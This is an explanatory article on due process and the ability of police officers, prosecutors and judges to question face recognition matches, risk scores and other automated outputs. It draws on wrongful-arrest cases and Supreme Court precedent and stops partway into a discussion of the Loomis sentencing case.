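# Due process and the power of police and judges to question automated decisions

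## Due process and the officials who decide

Due process is the constitutional duty of government to use fair procedures before it takes a person's liberty or property. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment places this duty on the federal government and the Fourteenth places it on the states. Judges developed most of its rules when people made official decisions from start to finish. Police officers, prosecutors and judges now often start from a machine output, meaning any match, alert, score, recommendation or text that software gives an official. How well the old protections still work depends a good deal on whether the official can question and reject that output.

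In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped a customer named Jason Killinger because the casino's face recognition system had flagged him as a possible match for a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph. Richard Jager, the police officer who answered the call, still arrested him for trespassing, as Biometric Update reported in *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager's body camera recorded him saying that there could "legitimately" be "a doppelgänger running around", according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. His doubt was correct and Killinger's documents supported it, but it made no difference to the arrest.

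### What the Constitution requires

The best-known list of what fair procedure involves comes from a welfare case. In the late 1960s, New York City used a paper procedure to end a recipient's public assistance. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified discussed it with the recipient, then recommended termination to a unit supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send the official a written statement but could not appear, speak or question anyone. The recipient could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

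The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients must be offered a hearing before their payments stop, because a mistaken cut-off could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live" while the dispute is resolved. The recipient must have timely notice of the reasons and an effective chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present arguments and evidence orally to the person who will decide. That person need not write a full opinion but should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The decision-maker must also be impartial. Some earlier involvement in the case is acceptable, but nobody may review a determination that they helped to make.

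Under New York's rules, as many as three officials looked at a file before the payments stopped. The procedure was still inadequate because the recipient could not appear before the official who reviewed the file. The same objection applies to a common proposal to have one more official check a machine's output by looking at the same screen.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, calls for agencies to tell people when an automated process has decided their case in whole or in part. The notice should contain enough detail for the person to see how the decision was made and what they would have to show to contest it. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, goes further in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), arguing that a "black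 box" system, one that does not disclose the factors it relies on, gives no notice at all.

Six years after the welfare case, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to require a prior hearing for everyone who loses benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, which he received for chronic anxiety and back strain, without first holding a hearing. The justices upheld the procedure, writing that due process calls for "such procedural protections as the particular situation demands", as quoted in a summary by Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site. To decide what a situation demands, a court weighs three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, along with the probable value of an extra safeguard in preventing one; and the government's interest, including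 the money and administrative effort the safeguard would require.

The *Mathews* test is not a formula, but invented numbers help to show how it works. Suppose that police stop people on face matches, that one match in fifty points to the wrong person, and that a ten-minute check of identity documents would expose half of those mistakes. The check then spares one person in every hundred a wrongful arrest and takes about seventeen hours of police time for each person spared. That seems a small burden compared with a night in jail. But if officers carry out the check and follow the match whatever the documents show, they spend the same time and prevent no wrongful arrests. A human check therefore has value under *Mathews* only if the people who do it sometimes change the outcome, and evidence is needed to establish whether they do.

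Neither of these decisions governs an arrest. The Fourth Amendment does, and it requires probable cause, meaning a sufficient factual basis to believe that the person committed a crime. Police do not give a suspect notice or a hearing first, and a judge considering an arrest warrant ordinarily hears only from the police. Due process governs most of what follows, including bail, trial and sentencing, but courts do not always use the *Mathews* weighing there. In *Medina v. California* (1992) the Supreme Court declined to apply it to the procedural rules of state criminal trials and instead considered whether a rule offended a deeply rooted principle of justice. The boundary between Fourth Amendment and due process claims is not always clear in practice, and Killinger's lawyers at first pleaded both.

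When police rely on a machine output to make an arrest, the suspect can point out a mistake beforehand only to the arresting officer. The suspect's protection at that stage depends almost entirely on the judgment of the officer and, where there is a warrant, the judge.

### Agency, authority and means

An official needs agency, authority and means to question a machine's output. An official has agency when they form their own judgment of the case rather than merely passing on the output. Authority is the legal and practical power to depart from the output. Means are the information, time, skill and independent evidence needed to test it.

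These words are convenient labels, not terms of constitutional law, though statutes and guidance contain near equivalents. European data protection guidance expects human review to come from someone with the "authority and competence" to change the decision. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. "Competence" covers only part of "means" as used here, because a highly competent reviewer may still have only two minutes for each file and nothing to compare the output with.

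An official can have the agency and authority to question an automated decision but lack the means. A judge who reviews applications for arrest warrants, for example, considers each one afresh and can refuse any of them, so she has full agency and authority. But if a detective writes that he identified the suspect with investigative tools and omits that software picked the face, she lacks the means to question the match because she does not know there was one. She needs a line in the application disclosing the software's role rather than more independence.

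Authority is harder to assess, because a legal power may be difficult to use. Jager telephoned his sergeant about the conflict between the match and the identity documents, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and settle the question with fingerprints. Jager later testified that the department's custom was to accept face matches from reputable businesses. As a rookie, he may have had the legal power to let Killinger go but very little practical ability to do so.

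Whether the officer had the means to question the match is also in dispute. The documents gave him independent evidence, but an officer's understanding of how much a match proves depends on training, and Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, described training as the issue that decides the city's liability. The casino's software had reported a 100 percent match. Face recognition estimates similarity, so no system can establish identity with certainty, and an officer who does not know this will take the number as proof of who the man is.

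Besides misread outputs, the errors an official might need to catch include unsuitable training data, software that does not follow the applicable law, and wrong or incomplete records about the individual, all of which Landau and colleagues list. A tool that works in probabilities will also produce some errors even when everyone does their job correctly. An officer on the street can often check a record against a document or a witness, but very few could discover from a single case that the developer had trained the system on poor data. One of the main disagreements between the views described below is how much of the testing individual officials can reasonably be expected to do and how much has to happen elsewhere.

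### From the officer to the sentencing judge

A cheque fraud case in Kentucky was handled by most of the kinds of people who can question an automated output. The facts come from a lawsuit that the arrested man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, later brought. The judge had to take them as true at that stage of the lawsuit, and the detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing.

In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a false Texas driving licence. The cashier refused, and the bank's cameras clearly recorded the man's face. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, Kilmer ran a still image through a face search, which compares an image with a database and returns the most similar faces. The results linked the image to a police mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile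 in another name. Kilmer accepted the match, although the two men in the images filed in the case have little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. His department's policy allowed officers to use face recognition for leads, but not as probable cause without further investigation.

Officers also receive other automated outputs at this stage. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) describes roadside cameras that search thousands of photographs for a vehicle within seconds, and sensors that classify a sound as probable gunfire, estimate its location and alert police in under a minute. Such alerts leave an officer less time for checking than Kilmer had, since he was working weeks after the event.

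Kilmer's sworn complaint to the judge who issued the warrant mentioned investigative tools and his own comparison of the mugshot with the video, but did not disclose the face search. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026), and saw good reason to think that the court would have refused the warrant if it had received a full account. Corroboration here means evidence that links a person to a crime and does not itself depend on the machine output. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest, unless the officer obtained it through knowingly or recklessly misleading statements that made a difference. This rule rests on the assumption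 that the judge who issued the warrant had an honest account to assess.

An officer's omissions from a warrant application can include other machine outputs. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), lawyers for a Florida man named Dillon allege that a warrant application omitted both the poor quality of the image behind a face match and a licence plate database query indicating that his vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. If they are right, the judge was told about the face match but not about the database result that pointed away from Dillon.

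Police arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida in January 2025. He spent about two weeks in custody, part of it after extradition to Kentucky, before he got bail. In many American courts, including Kentucky's, the judge who decides on bail can see a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will miss court or be arrested or convicted again. The score does not assess whether the defendant committed the crime charged, so it cannot show that police have arrested the wrong man.

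Prosecutors usually see the output secondhand, in a police file that software may also have drafted. In March a grand jury indicted Osorio on two charges. In May, four months after his arrest, prosecutors dropped the case for good because Osorio had proved that he was at work in Nebraska when the cheque was presented.

Most defendants lack such a clear alibi, and their lawyers need to know that a search took place. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a police report can credit an identification to subsequent investigation, or to an officer's training and experience, when an algorithm made the first connection. Even when the defence learns of a search, getting the details can take years. Francisco Arteaga, a robbery suspect whom police had found through face recognition, spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while fighting for information about the system,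 according to Duke Law. In *State v. Miles*, a murder prosecution in New Jersey, Justice Douglas Fasciale declined to set a rigid checklist for disclosure but wrote that basic information about the technology will in most cases be "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief in the case.

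Osorio's case never reached a sentencing judge. If it had, the judge might have found another risk score in the file. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of such scores at sentencing, with cautions, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A sentencing judge has wide authority to disregard a score and time to think about it, but is more likely to lack the means to question it, since neither the judge nor the defence may know how the software weighs what it measures.

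### Too much trust and too little

Officials who have the power to depart from an automated output may not use that power well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine output despite contrary information, or without looking for any. Jager acted on the match despite having contrary documents, and Kilmer, on Osorio's account, did nothing to corroborate his. Neither arrest proves a psychological bias, though. Jager was following a sergeant's instruction and a department custom, and either could have led an officer with no particular faith in computers to make the same arrest.

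Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine output even when it is reliable. A judge who sees one badly wrong risk score may ignore the next fifty, even when the judge's own predictions would be wrong more often. This problem gets less attention in writing about wrongful arrests, because a person who goes free does not sue the officer who ignored a correct match. But it can still harm victims, or defendants whom a low score would have helped.

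The rate at which officials override a machine, or depart from its recommendation, is hard to interpret from outside. If a group of judges overrides a risk score in only 3 percent of cases, they may be deferring to it too readily, which is called automation bias, or the score may be excellent. If they override it in 40 percent, they may be exercising independent judgment or ignoring good information. Telling these apart requires knowing how the cases turned out, which is often difficult because no one can observe whether a person in jail would have come to court if released.

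There are four broad, competing views of what due process requires in these conditions. The first is that the official must judge each case personally, and that a decision that merely passes on a machine's output is unfair even when it is correct. The second focuses on the person affected, who must be able to see and test the basis of the decision, whoever or whatever produced it. The third is that fair procedure exists to prevent mistakes, so officials should override software less where it makes fewer mistakes than they do. The fourth is that no officer or judge can audit a system one case at a time, so institutions must test it, limit its use and monitor its results before anyone has to rely on it.

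## The view that an official must judge each case personally

The legal case for requiring an official's personal judgment rests mostly on two disputes that long predate concerns about software. One was over fees for selling cattle in Kansas City, and the other was over a deportation.

### The one who decides must hear

In 1930 the Secretary of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the fees that market agencies charged for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard oral argument, and in June 1933 the Secretary signed an order that cut the fees. The agencies challenged the order in fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him in private.

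In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that market agencies had not had the hearing the law promised them if, as they alleged, the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, meaning that the Secretary had to weigh the evidence himself before he made findings on it. The Secretary did not have to attend the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence, subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing.

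Hughes also rejected an argument that people now make for automated decisions, that a court need only ask whether the evidence supports the result, regardless of who reached it. He reasoned that courts treat an official's findings as conclusive only because they assume the official has considered the evidence and conscientiously drawn a conclusion from it.

The ruling interpreted the Packers and Stockyards Act, which required a "full hearing", and Hughes said that he did not need to consider the Constitution. Two years later, in the same dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court linked the statutory hearing to the requirements of fairness that are "of the essence of due process" in trial-like proceedings. *Morgan* is therefore good evidence of what due process means, but it is not a constitutional holding.

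The deportation case concerned Joseph Accardi, an Italian who had entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He admitted that the government could deport him and asked it to suspend the deportation. Regulations left that decision to the discretion of the Board of Immigration Appeals. Accardi alleged that before the Board ruled against him, the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, including Accardi.

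In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Accardi should have a chance to prove his allegations. Justice Tom Clark wrote that an official with discretion must use it "according to his own understanding and conscience". He thought it naive to expect the Attorney General to have given the Board a direct order, so Accardi's claim could succeed without one. If the allegations were true, the Board had failed to make the decision that the regulations assigned to it, and that was enough to require a new hearing, whether or not Accardi deserved to stay.

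### From a list to a score

Suppose a state requires a parole official to hold a hearing and gives her discretion over release. Software rates a prisoner as high risk. The official reads the rating, lets the prisoner speak, and refuses parole because the rating is high, without having looked at what went into the rating.

Her decision rests on a finding that the prisoner is likely to offend again. The software reached that finding from his record, his conduct in prison and any other data it used. She has seen its conclusion but has not weighed the evidence herself. The software produced the rating before the hearing, so nothing the prisoner said could affect it. Nobody who heard him made the finding that kept him in prison. Similarly, in the stockyards case, the Acting Secretary heard the argument, but the Secretary made the decision without hearing it.

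Under Accardi's case the objection is slightly different. The state gave the choice to this official, but if she treats a high rating as settling the matter, the outcome depends on whoever set the boundary between "medium" and "high", probably a developer or manager who has never heard of the prisoner. A court would not need to find that she used her discretion badly, because she did not use it. The objection would hold even if the prisoner later committed another crime.

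She could have used the same rating lawfully. Hughes allowed assistants to sift evidence, and software that summarizes a long file does similar work. Suppose the rating counts a missed appointment against the prisoner, and he explains that he was in hospital that day. An official meets the requirement in *Morgan* if she checks the entry, sees that the software could not have taken his hospital stay into account, and then decides how much weight the rating still deserves.

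The later history of both cases shows how hard this duty is to enforce. Accardi got his hearing, but Board members testified that they had decided freely, and he lost. The evidence showed that there was a deportation programme rather than a list as such, and that one member definitely knew it covered Accardi. An appeals court still thought that the Attorney General's statements had influenced the Board unconsciously. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court would not overturn the trial judge's finding on "speculation on the effect of subconscious psychological pressures".

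Automation bias is this kind of pressure. A judge may sincerely believe that she weighs each risk score yet follow nearly all of them. On the 1955 reading, she has not let anyone dictate her decision, so *Accardi* gives the defendant no remedy.

Justice Hugo Black dissented. The Board's members held office at the Attorney General's pleasure, and Black did not believe they could be oblivious to a programme their chief had publicised so widely. He also pointed out that the Attorney General wanted Accardi deported as a racketeer, but the Board had seen no evidence that he was one and had found that he was "considered a person of good moral character". Black thought the Attorney General might have confused Accardi with someone else. An official who receives a mistaken face match is similarly given a damaging label from unseen files that may describe another person.

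The stockyards dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the last time in 1941. At trial, the agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary about how he had read the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said this questioning should never have happened, because courts do not examine judges about their reasoning and owe administrators the same respect. The order under challenge set the same rates as the 1933 order. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, complained that the examiner had left nearly every cost finding unchanged "even to the fourth decimal place", but the majority accepted that the Secretary had weighed the newer evidence.

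A person claiming that an official merely passed on a score will therefore usually need evidence from outside the official's mind. A written instruction to follow the score would help, as would a caseload that allows two minutes per file or a remark by an official. Accardi, for example, said an immigration commissioner had told his lawyer that nothing could be done because Accardi's name was on the list.

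### Respect, participation and shared risk

A legislature could repeal the statute in one of these cases, and an agency could rewrite the regulations in the other. Several philosophers and legal scholars have tried to explain why a government that did so would still wrong the people it dealt with.

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, argued in *American Constitutional Law* that consulting people about what is done to them is part of treating them as persons rather than things. Jerry Mashaw, in *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), based a theory of due process on dignity, arguing that a procedure can damage a person's self-respect even if it reaches the right result. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), argued that applying a law to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a derelict building, because the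 person has a view of the matter and legal procedure should make room for it.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Lon Fuller argued that adjudication differs from voting or bargaining because the affected party takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. Taking part in this way has a point only if the argument can change the result. If software has computed a score from a fixed list of inputs before the hearing, and the official intends to follow that score, the party's argument will not change the result.

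This is a strong objection to an official who defers automatically, but it does not show that a human must decide. Software that could revise its conclusion in response to a new argument might offer participation in Fuller's sense, and language models can already do something like this.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues for a version of this view in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021). He says that in all but trivial or routine cases, people should have a chance to explain their side, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. He concedes that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has decided whether the judgment must be human. He argues that people who face prison or the loss of benefits are owed a decision-maker who can understand what those things are like. He complains that courts applying the *Mathews* test often overlook how short procedures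 affect a claimant's dignity.

Pasquale imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let it monitor their social media and accept that a machine learning program may end their benefits without appeal. He thinks this arrangement would offend claimants' dignity even if those who lost their benefits could apply again, because a person should make a decision this serious. Someone who puts more weight on free choice would object that claimants can judge for themselves whether $20 is worth it. Pasquale replies that a government should not tempt vulnerable people to sell basic rights, even if they would be better off by some calculations.

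The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds of political equality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they expect the argument that humans catch errors machines miss to weaken as machines improve. They propose instead that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who could one day be the defendant has reason to take the verdict seriously, and the defendant can see the verdict as something that citizens impose on themselves. Because software cannot go to prison, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only when there are robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this shared exposure makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

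Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ability of judge and judged to swap roles serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in another way. That ability could then be essential only while humans do the judging. The reply works against anyone who values the ability for its results, but less well against Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who think it would matter even if it made no decision more accurate.

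A bigger difficulty is that exposure to the law is very uneven in practice. A federal judge who sentences people for selling drugs on the street runs little risk of facing that charge. The argument is also mainly about replacing judges. To apply it to a judge who reads a risk score, we have to add that her own exposure can affect the outcome only if she deliberates. That seems right, and it makes the argument a reason to protect judges' agency as well as to keep humans in the job.

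### Explaining a suspicion

Police officers do not hold hearings, so *Morgan* has little bearing on arrests. The nearest equivalent is the probable cause requirement. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, argues that officers must be able to explain why the facts they observed point to wrongdoing, and that a high probability of wrongdoing is not a substitute for that explanation.

Brennan-Marquez imagines a "Contraband Detector" that uses more than a hundred variables to identify homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It is right about 80 percent of the time, but it displays only an address, without reasons. Police ask a judge for a warrant to search 285 Court Street, Apartment 2L, and the only fact they can offer is the tool's success rate. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, because a judge ought to be able to check whether an explanation makes sense, compare it with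 the best innocent account of the same facts, and ask whether it is consistent with other constitutional and legal values. A judge can't do any of this with only a success rate.

The success rate also doesn't show what could go wrong at this address. If police search ten homes because the detector flagged them, they should expect to force their way into about two where there are no weapons. The detector may have flagged Apartment 2L because a former tenant bought ammunition. A judge who knew that could ask when the tenant moved out. A tool with a good record can still rely on a bad reason in a particular case. Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, cites an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to recognise snow, since wolves appear in snow more often.

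This defence treats explanation as a way to catch mistakes, so someone who cares only about accuracy could accept it until the tools improve. Brennan-Marquez thinks judges also protect values that may conflict with accuracy, and that a search based on a reliable but unexplained prediction would therefore be wrong even if it turned up a weapon.

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, observes that courts have consistently found evidence of mere statistical likelihood insufficiently individualised when humans produced it. Brennan-Marquez adapts his example from one by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which a study finds marijuana in 60 percent of Harvard dormitory rooms and police rely on it to search one of them. That study applies equally to every room, but the detector selects a particular apartment, so the objection to the detector has to be that reasons are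 missing. Berman thinks that courts will have to revisit the question because AI predictions will be more accurate than human ones and more tempting to use.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), agrees that probable cause involves explanation as well as probability, but disputes the claim that machines, because they ultimately produce numbers, cannot contribute the explanations that warrants need. He thinks the imaginary detector hides flaws in the argument and that policy should start from how real machines work. A licence plate alert, for example, can come with the photograph, the time and the entry that triggered it. An officer can use these to explain a stop without understanding how the software reads plates.

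Brennan-Marquez accepts that a tool's output, like a drug dog's alert, can be one of the facts in an officer's explanation if the officer and the judge can understand it. In Reno, a duty to explain would have required Officer Jager to say why the casino's match outweighed Killinger's identity documents. The ruling in Osorio's suit fits this approach, although the judge discussed corroboration rather than explanation.

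### The sentencing guidelines

American courts argued for years about numerical recommendations before risk scores became common. From 1987, federal judges sentenced defendants under guidelines that worked rather like a scoring system. The judge gave the offence a level from 1 to 43, adjusted it for facts such as the weight of drugs, placed the defendant in one of six criminal history categories, and read a range of months from a table. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 required a sentence within that range unless the case had a feature that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. Judges heard each defendant but had little authority to sentence by their own view of what the defendant deserved.

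The guidelines stopped being mandatory with *United States v. Booker* (2005), a drug case. Evidence at Freddie Booker's trial showed that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which with his record gave a maximum of just under 22 years under the guidelines. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had also possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the minimum to 30 years, which the judge imposed. The Supreme Court held that raising his sentence this way violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. A different majority of justices remedied this by making the guidelines advisory.

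*Booker* gave judges back much of their sentencing authority, but it does not show that due process entitles a defendant to a judge with discretion over the sentence. The constitutional violation was that a judge had found facts that a jury should have found. Congress could have kept binding guidelines and had juries find those facts. In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the Court had said that Congress may set criminal punishments without giving judges any sentencing discretion. The main exception is the death penalty, where the Eighth Amendment requires individual consideration.

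If a legislature may impose a fixed ten-year sentence on everyone who commits a certain crime, due process cannot require a personal judgment about each sentence. A binding risk score would be harder to defend, because a fixed sentence follows from what the jury found the defendant did, while a score may also depend on facts no jury finds, such as age, employment or where the defendant lives. If a high score raised the maximum sentence the judge could lawfully impose, the defendant could object on the same ground as Booker. A score based only on prior convictions might escape this objection, because prior convictions are an exception to the jury rule.

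The advisory sentencing guidelines are a better model for using advisory risk scores. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Court told sentencing judges to calculate the guidelines range correctly, hear both sides, assess the individual case without presuming that the range is reasonable, and explain the sentence. A judge who treated a risk score this way would satisfy both *Morgan* and *Accardi*.

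An advisory number can still influence a judge. When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, the sentencing guidelines suggested 30 to 37 months in prison. By the time he was sentenced, new guidelines suggested 70 to 87 months, and he got 70. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Court held that using the newer range was an unconstitutional retroactive increase in punishment, even though the judge had been free to ignore it. The majority relied partly on evidence that sentences tend to move with the guidelines. In 1955, by contrast, the Court had refused to infer from one Board's circumstances that it had been influenced. A defendant who objects to a risk score would therefore be helped by evidence of how such scores affect many judges' decisions.

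### Reasons and doubt

Recent supporters of the view have shifted attention from what goes on in an official's mind to the reasons the official can be asked to give. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that are specific to the case, open to review, and written by a human judge who can defend them, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He would allow software that supports a decision and forbid software that replaces it, depending on whether the judge's own reasoning still legally decides the case.

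De Oliveira says that statistical systems cannot supply such reasons because their outputs are correlations. This is a fair description of risk scores, but it is less convincing for language models, which can write a fluent justification that discusses the facts of one case. If a judge signs such a text, the losing party receives specific reasons that an appeal court can review. However, the judge may not hold those reasons or be able to answer for them, so De Oliveira's argument depends mostly on his requirement of human authorship.

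Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, made a related argument about doubt in May 2026. In the film *Mercy*, released that January, an AI judge tells a man accused of murder that he must lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 percent to survive. Chakravarti objects that a jury's doubt is more than a quantity, because jurors have to work out what kind of doubt they have and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is insufficient.

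Two jurors might both feel 90 percent sure of a defendant's guilt. One worries that the only witness stood far away in bad light. The other has misunderstood the phone records, which a few minutes' discussion would clear up. The jurors should respond to their doubts differently, but a single score cannot express that difference. More elaborate software might, by listing which evidence is weak and why, so the example does not prove that a juror's doubt could never be computed.

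Chakravarti's other point does not depend on the limits of software. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced reasonable doubt to medieval Christian jurors who feared taking on a judgment that belonged to God. A unanimous verdict let twelve people share the moral burden. On her account, jurors who struggle with doubt are accepting responsibility for punishing someone, and a machine that removed the struggle would remove some of the responsibility too. This argument applies well to jurors and sentencing judges, but much less well to an officer deciding whether to stop a car, who needs only modest suspicion and has to act quickly.

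### Laboratories, informants and arbitrary people

Officials have long relied on information they cannot check themselves. Judges accept drug analyses without repeating the chemistry, and police act on tips from people they have never met. If that is lawful, anyone who objects to officials relying on software needs to explain how it is different.

In each of these areas the courts have added ways to test the source. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter saying that a couple were bringing drugs from Florida. The Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone did not justify a warrant, but upheld the warrant because officers had confirmed the travel plans the letter predicted. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Court held that prosecutors could not rely on a laboratory certificate alone to prove that a substance was cocaine if the defendant had no chance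 to question the analyst. Officials and juries could use expertise they did not share because someone had checked it or could be questioned about it.

Drug dogs are a harder case for Brennan-Marquez. The Court held in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) that a dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has performed well in a proper training or certification programme and the defendant can contest its reliability. Like the Contraband Detector, a dog cannot explain its alert. The best reply is that everyone understands why an alert suggests drugs, which is that the dog smelled them, whereas no such account connects a hundred undisclosed variables to a gun in Apartment 2L. Still, the dog cases show that courts do not demand a full explanation of how a detection method works. A face search falls somewhere between the dog and the Detector, because people understand what it means for two faces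 to look alike but not why software ranked one face above another.

Checklists raise a different problem, because officials often adopt them to make their decisions less personal. Two judges can give very different sentences for the same conduct, and reducing that disparity was a major reason for the federal sentencing guidelines. A person who receives a harsh sentence because of a judge's mood or prejudice gets little comfort from knowing that the judge decided it personally. The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and argues against a general right to a human decision.

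Waldman replies that automated systems are just as prone to error, bias and arbitrariness as people, and are harder to challenge because even experts may not know how they reached a result. The journalist Elie Mystal makes a similar case in the opinion article *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?* (2026), arguing that American courts already treat Black defendants unfairly and that AI will reproduce that bias in a proprietary form that lawyers cannot challenge on appeal.

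These replies show that software is not automatically less arbitrary than a judge, but not that the judge is better. Waldman's claim that machines are equally prone to error cannot be true of every tool and every official. A judge's reasons are not a complete record of why she decided as she did. They have the more limited advantage that the losing party can point to a mistake in them, and another judge can reverse the decision because of it.

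### The version that survives

These cases give little support to a general right to have a human make every official decision, and the philosophical arguments do not establish one for routine matters. There is much stronger support for a narrower duty that applies where the law requires a hearing or leaves a choice to an official. That official should look at the important evidence behind a machine output, consider the person's answer to it, be willing to depart from it, and give reasons that do more than repeat the score. This duty demands more than Virginia's statute on AI in criminal justice decisions, which roughly requires only that a person be involved somewhere in the process.

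One way to test whether an official judged a case personally is to ask what would have led them to depart from the automated output in that case. An official who made a judgment can usually name something, such as a mistaken entry in the record or a convincing alibi. One who can think of nothing has probably passed on the machine's decision. A supervisor or an appeal court can also check whether the written reasons contain anything besides the score, without having to settle what the official was thinking.

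To justify an arrest or search, an officer must give an explanation that a judge can compare with an innocent one. The explanation may include a face match or an alert. The officer does not need to understand the software in detail, but must say what the output is evidence of and how it fits with the other facts, including those that suggest otherwise.

Legislatures can still replace discretion with a fixed rule, and the duty to judge each case personally gives little protection against an official who sincerely considers every case but always agrees with the software. The duty also assumes that officials can see the evidence behind the output. A parole official cannot check a rating if the vendor keeps the inputs secret.

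## The view that decisions must be open to testing

A vendor's secrecy is a problem for the prisoner as well as for the parole official. Some scholars and judges therefore begin with the person affected. In their view, an official's power to disagree with software is meaningless if nobody involved in the decision can check the software.

### Who pays to look inside

Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), wrote about programs that ended people's Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, often without any official making the decision. They could still ask for a hearing, but hearing officers tended to presume the computer was right. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result. Citron's examples were the benefits systems of Colorado and Texas.

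An expert who explained the system might overcome the officer's presumption. Citron expected that courts applying the *Mathews* test would not require one, because working out a system's logic costs a great deal at the start, while the benefit comes gradually as individual decisions are corrected.

Suppose an independent audit of a risk score costs $500,000 and one defendant asks for it. A court that weighs the full cost against that defendant's interest in a correct score will almost certainly refuse the request. But if the software scores 5,000 people a year, the audit costs $100 for each person scored in one year.

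The benefit is also larger when the court counts everyone affected. Suppose the audit has a one-in-five chance of finding a mistake that affects 4 percent of scores, or 200 people. On average, it would correct 40 scores in its first year, at $12,500 each. That is a high price if the score decides only how often someone reports to a probation officer, but a modest one if a wrong score adds six months in prison, which would cost the public more than $12,500 in many states.

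Correcting a software mistake is especially likely to help many people. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets her own files wrong, but a mistake in a program affects everyone whose case it handles. Citron observed that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code.

*Mathews* lets a court consider people other than the one in front of it, because it requires judges to weigh the risk of error in the "generality of cases". This is difficult in practice because one defendant's lawyer seldom knows anything about the other 4,999 people and has no budget to investigate on their behalf.

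### Eric Loomis's score

The leading American case on secret software at sentencing began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. According to the state supreme court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges but agreed with him that the judge could still consider them.

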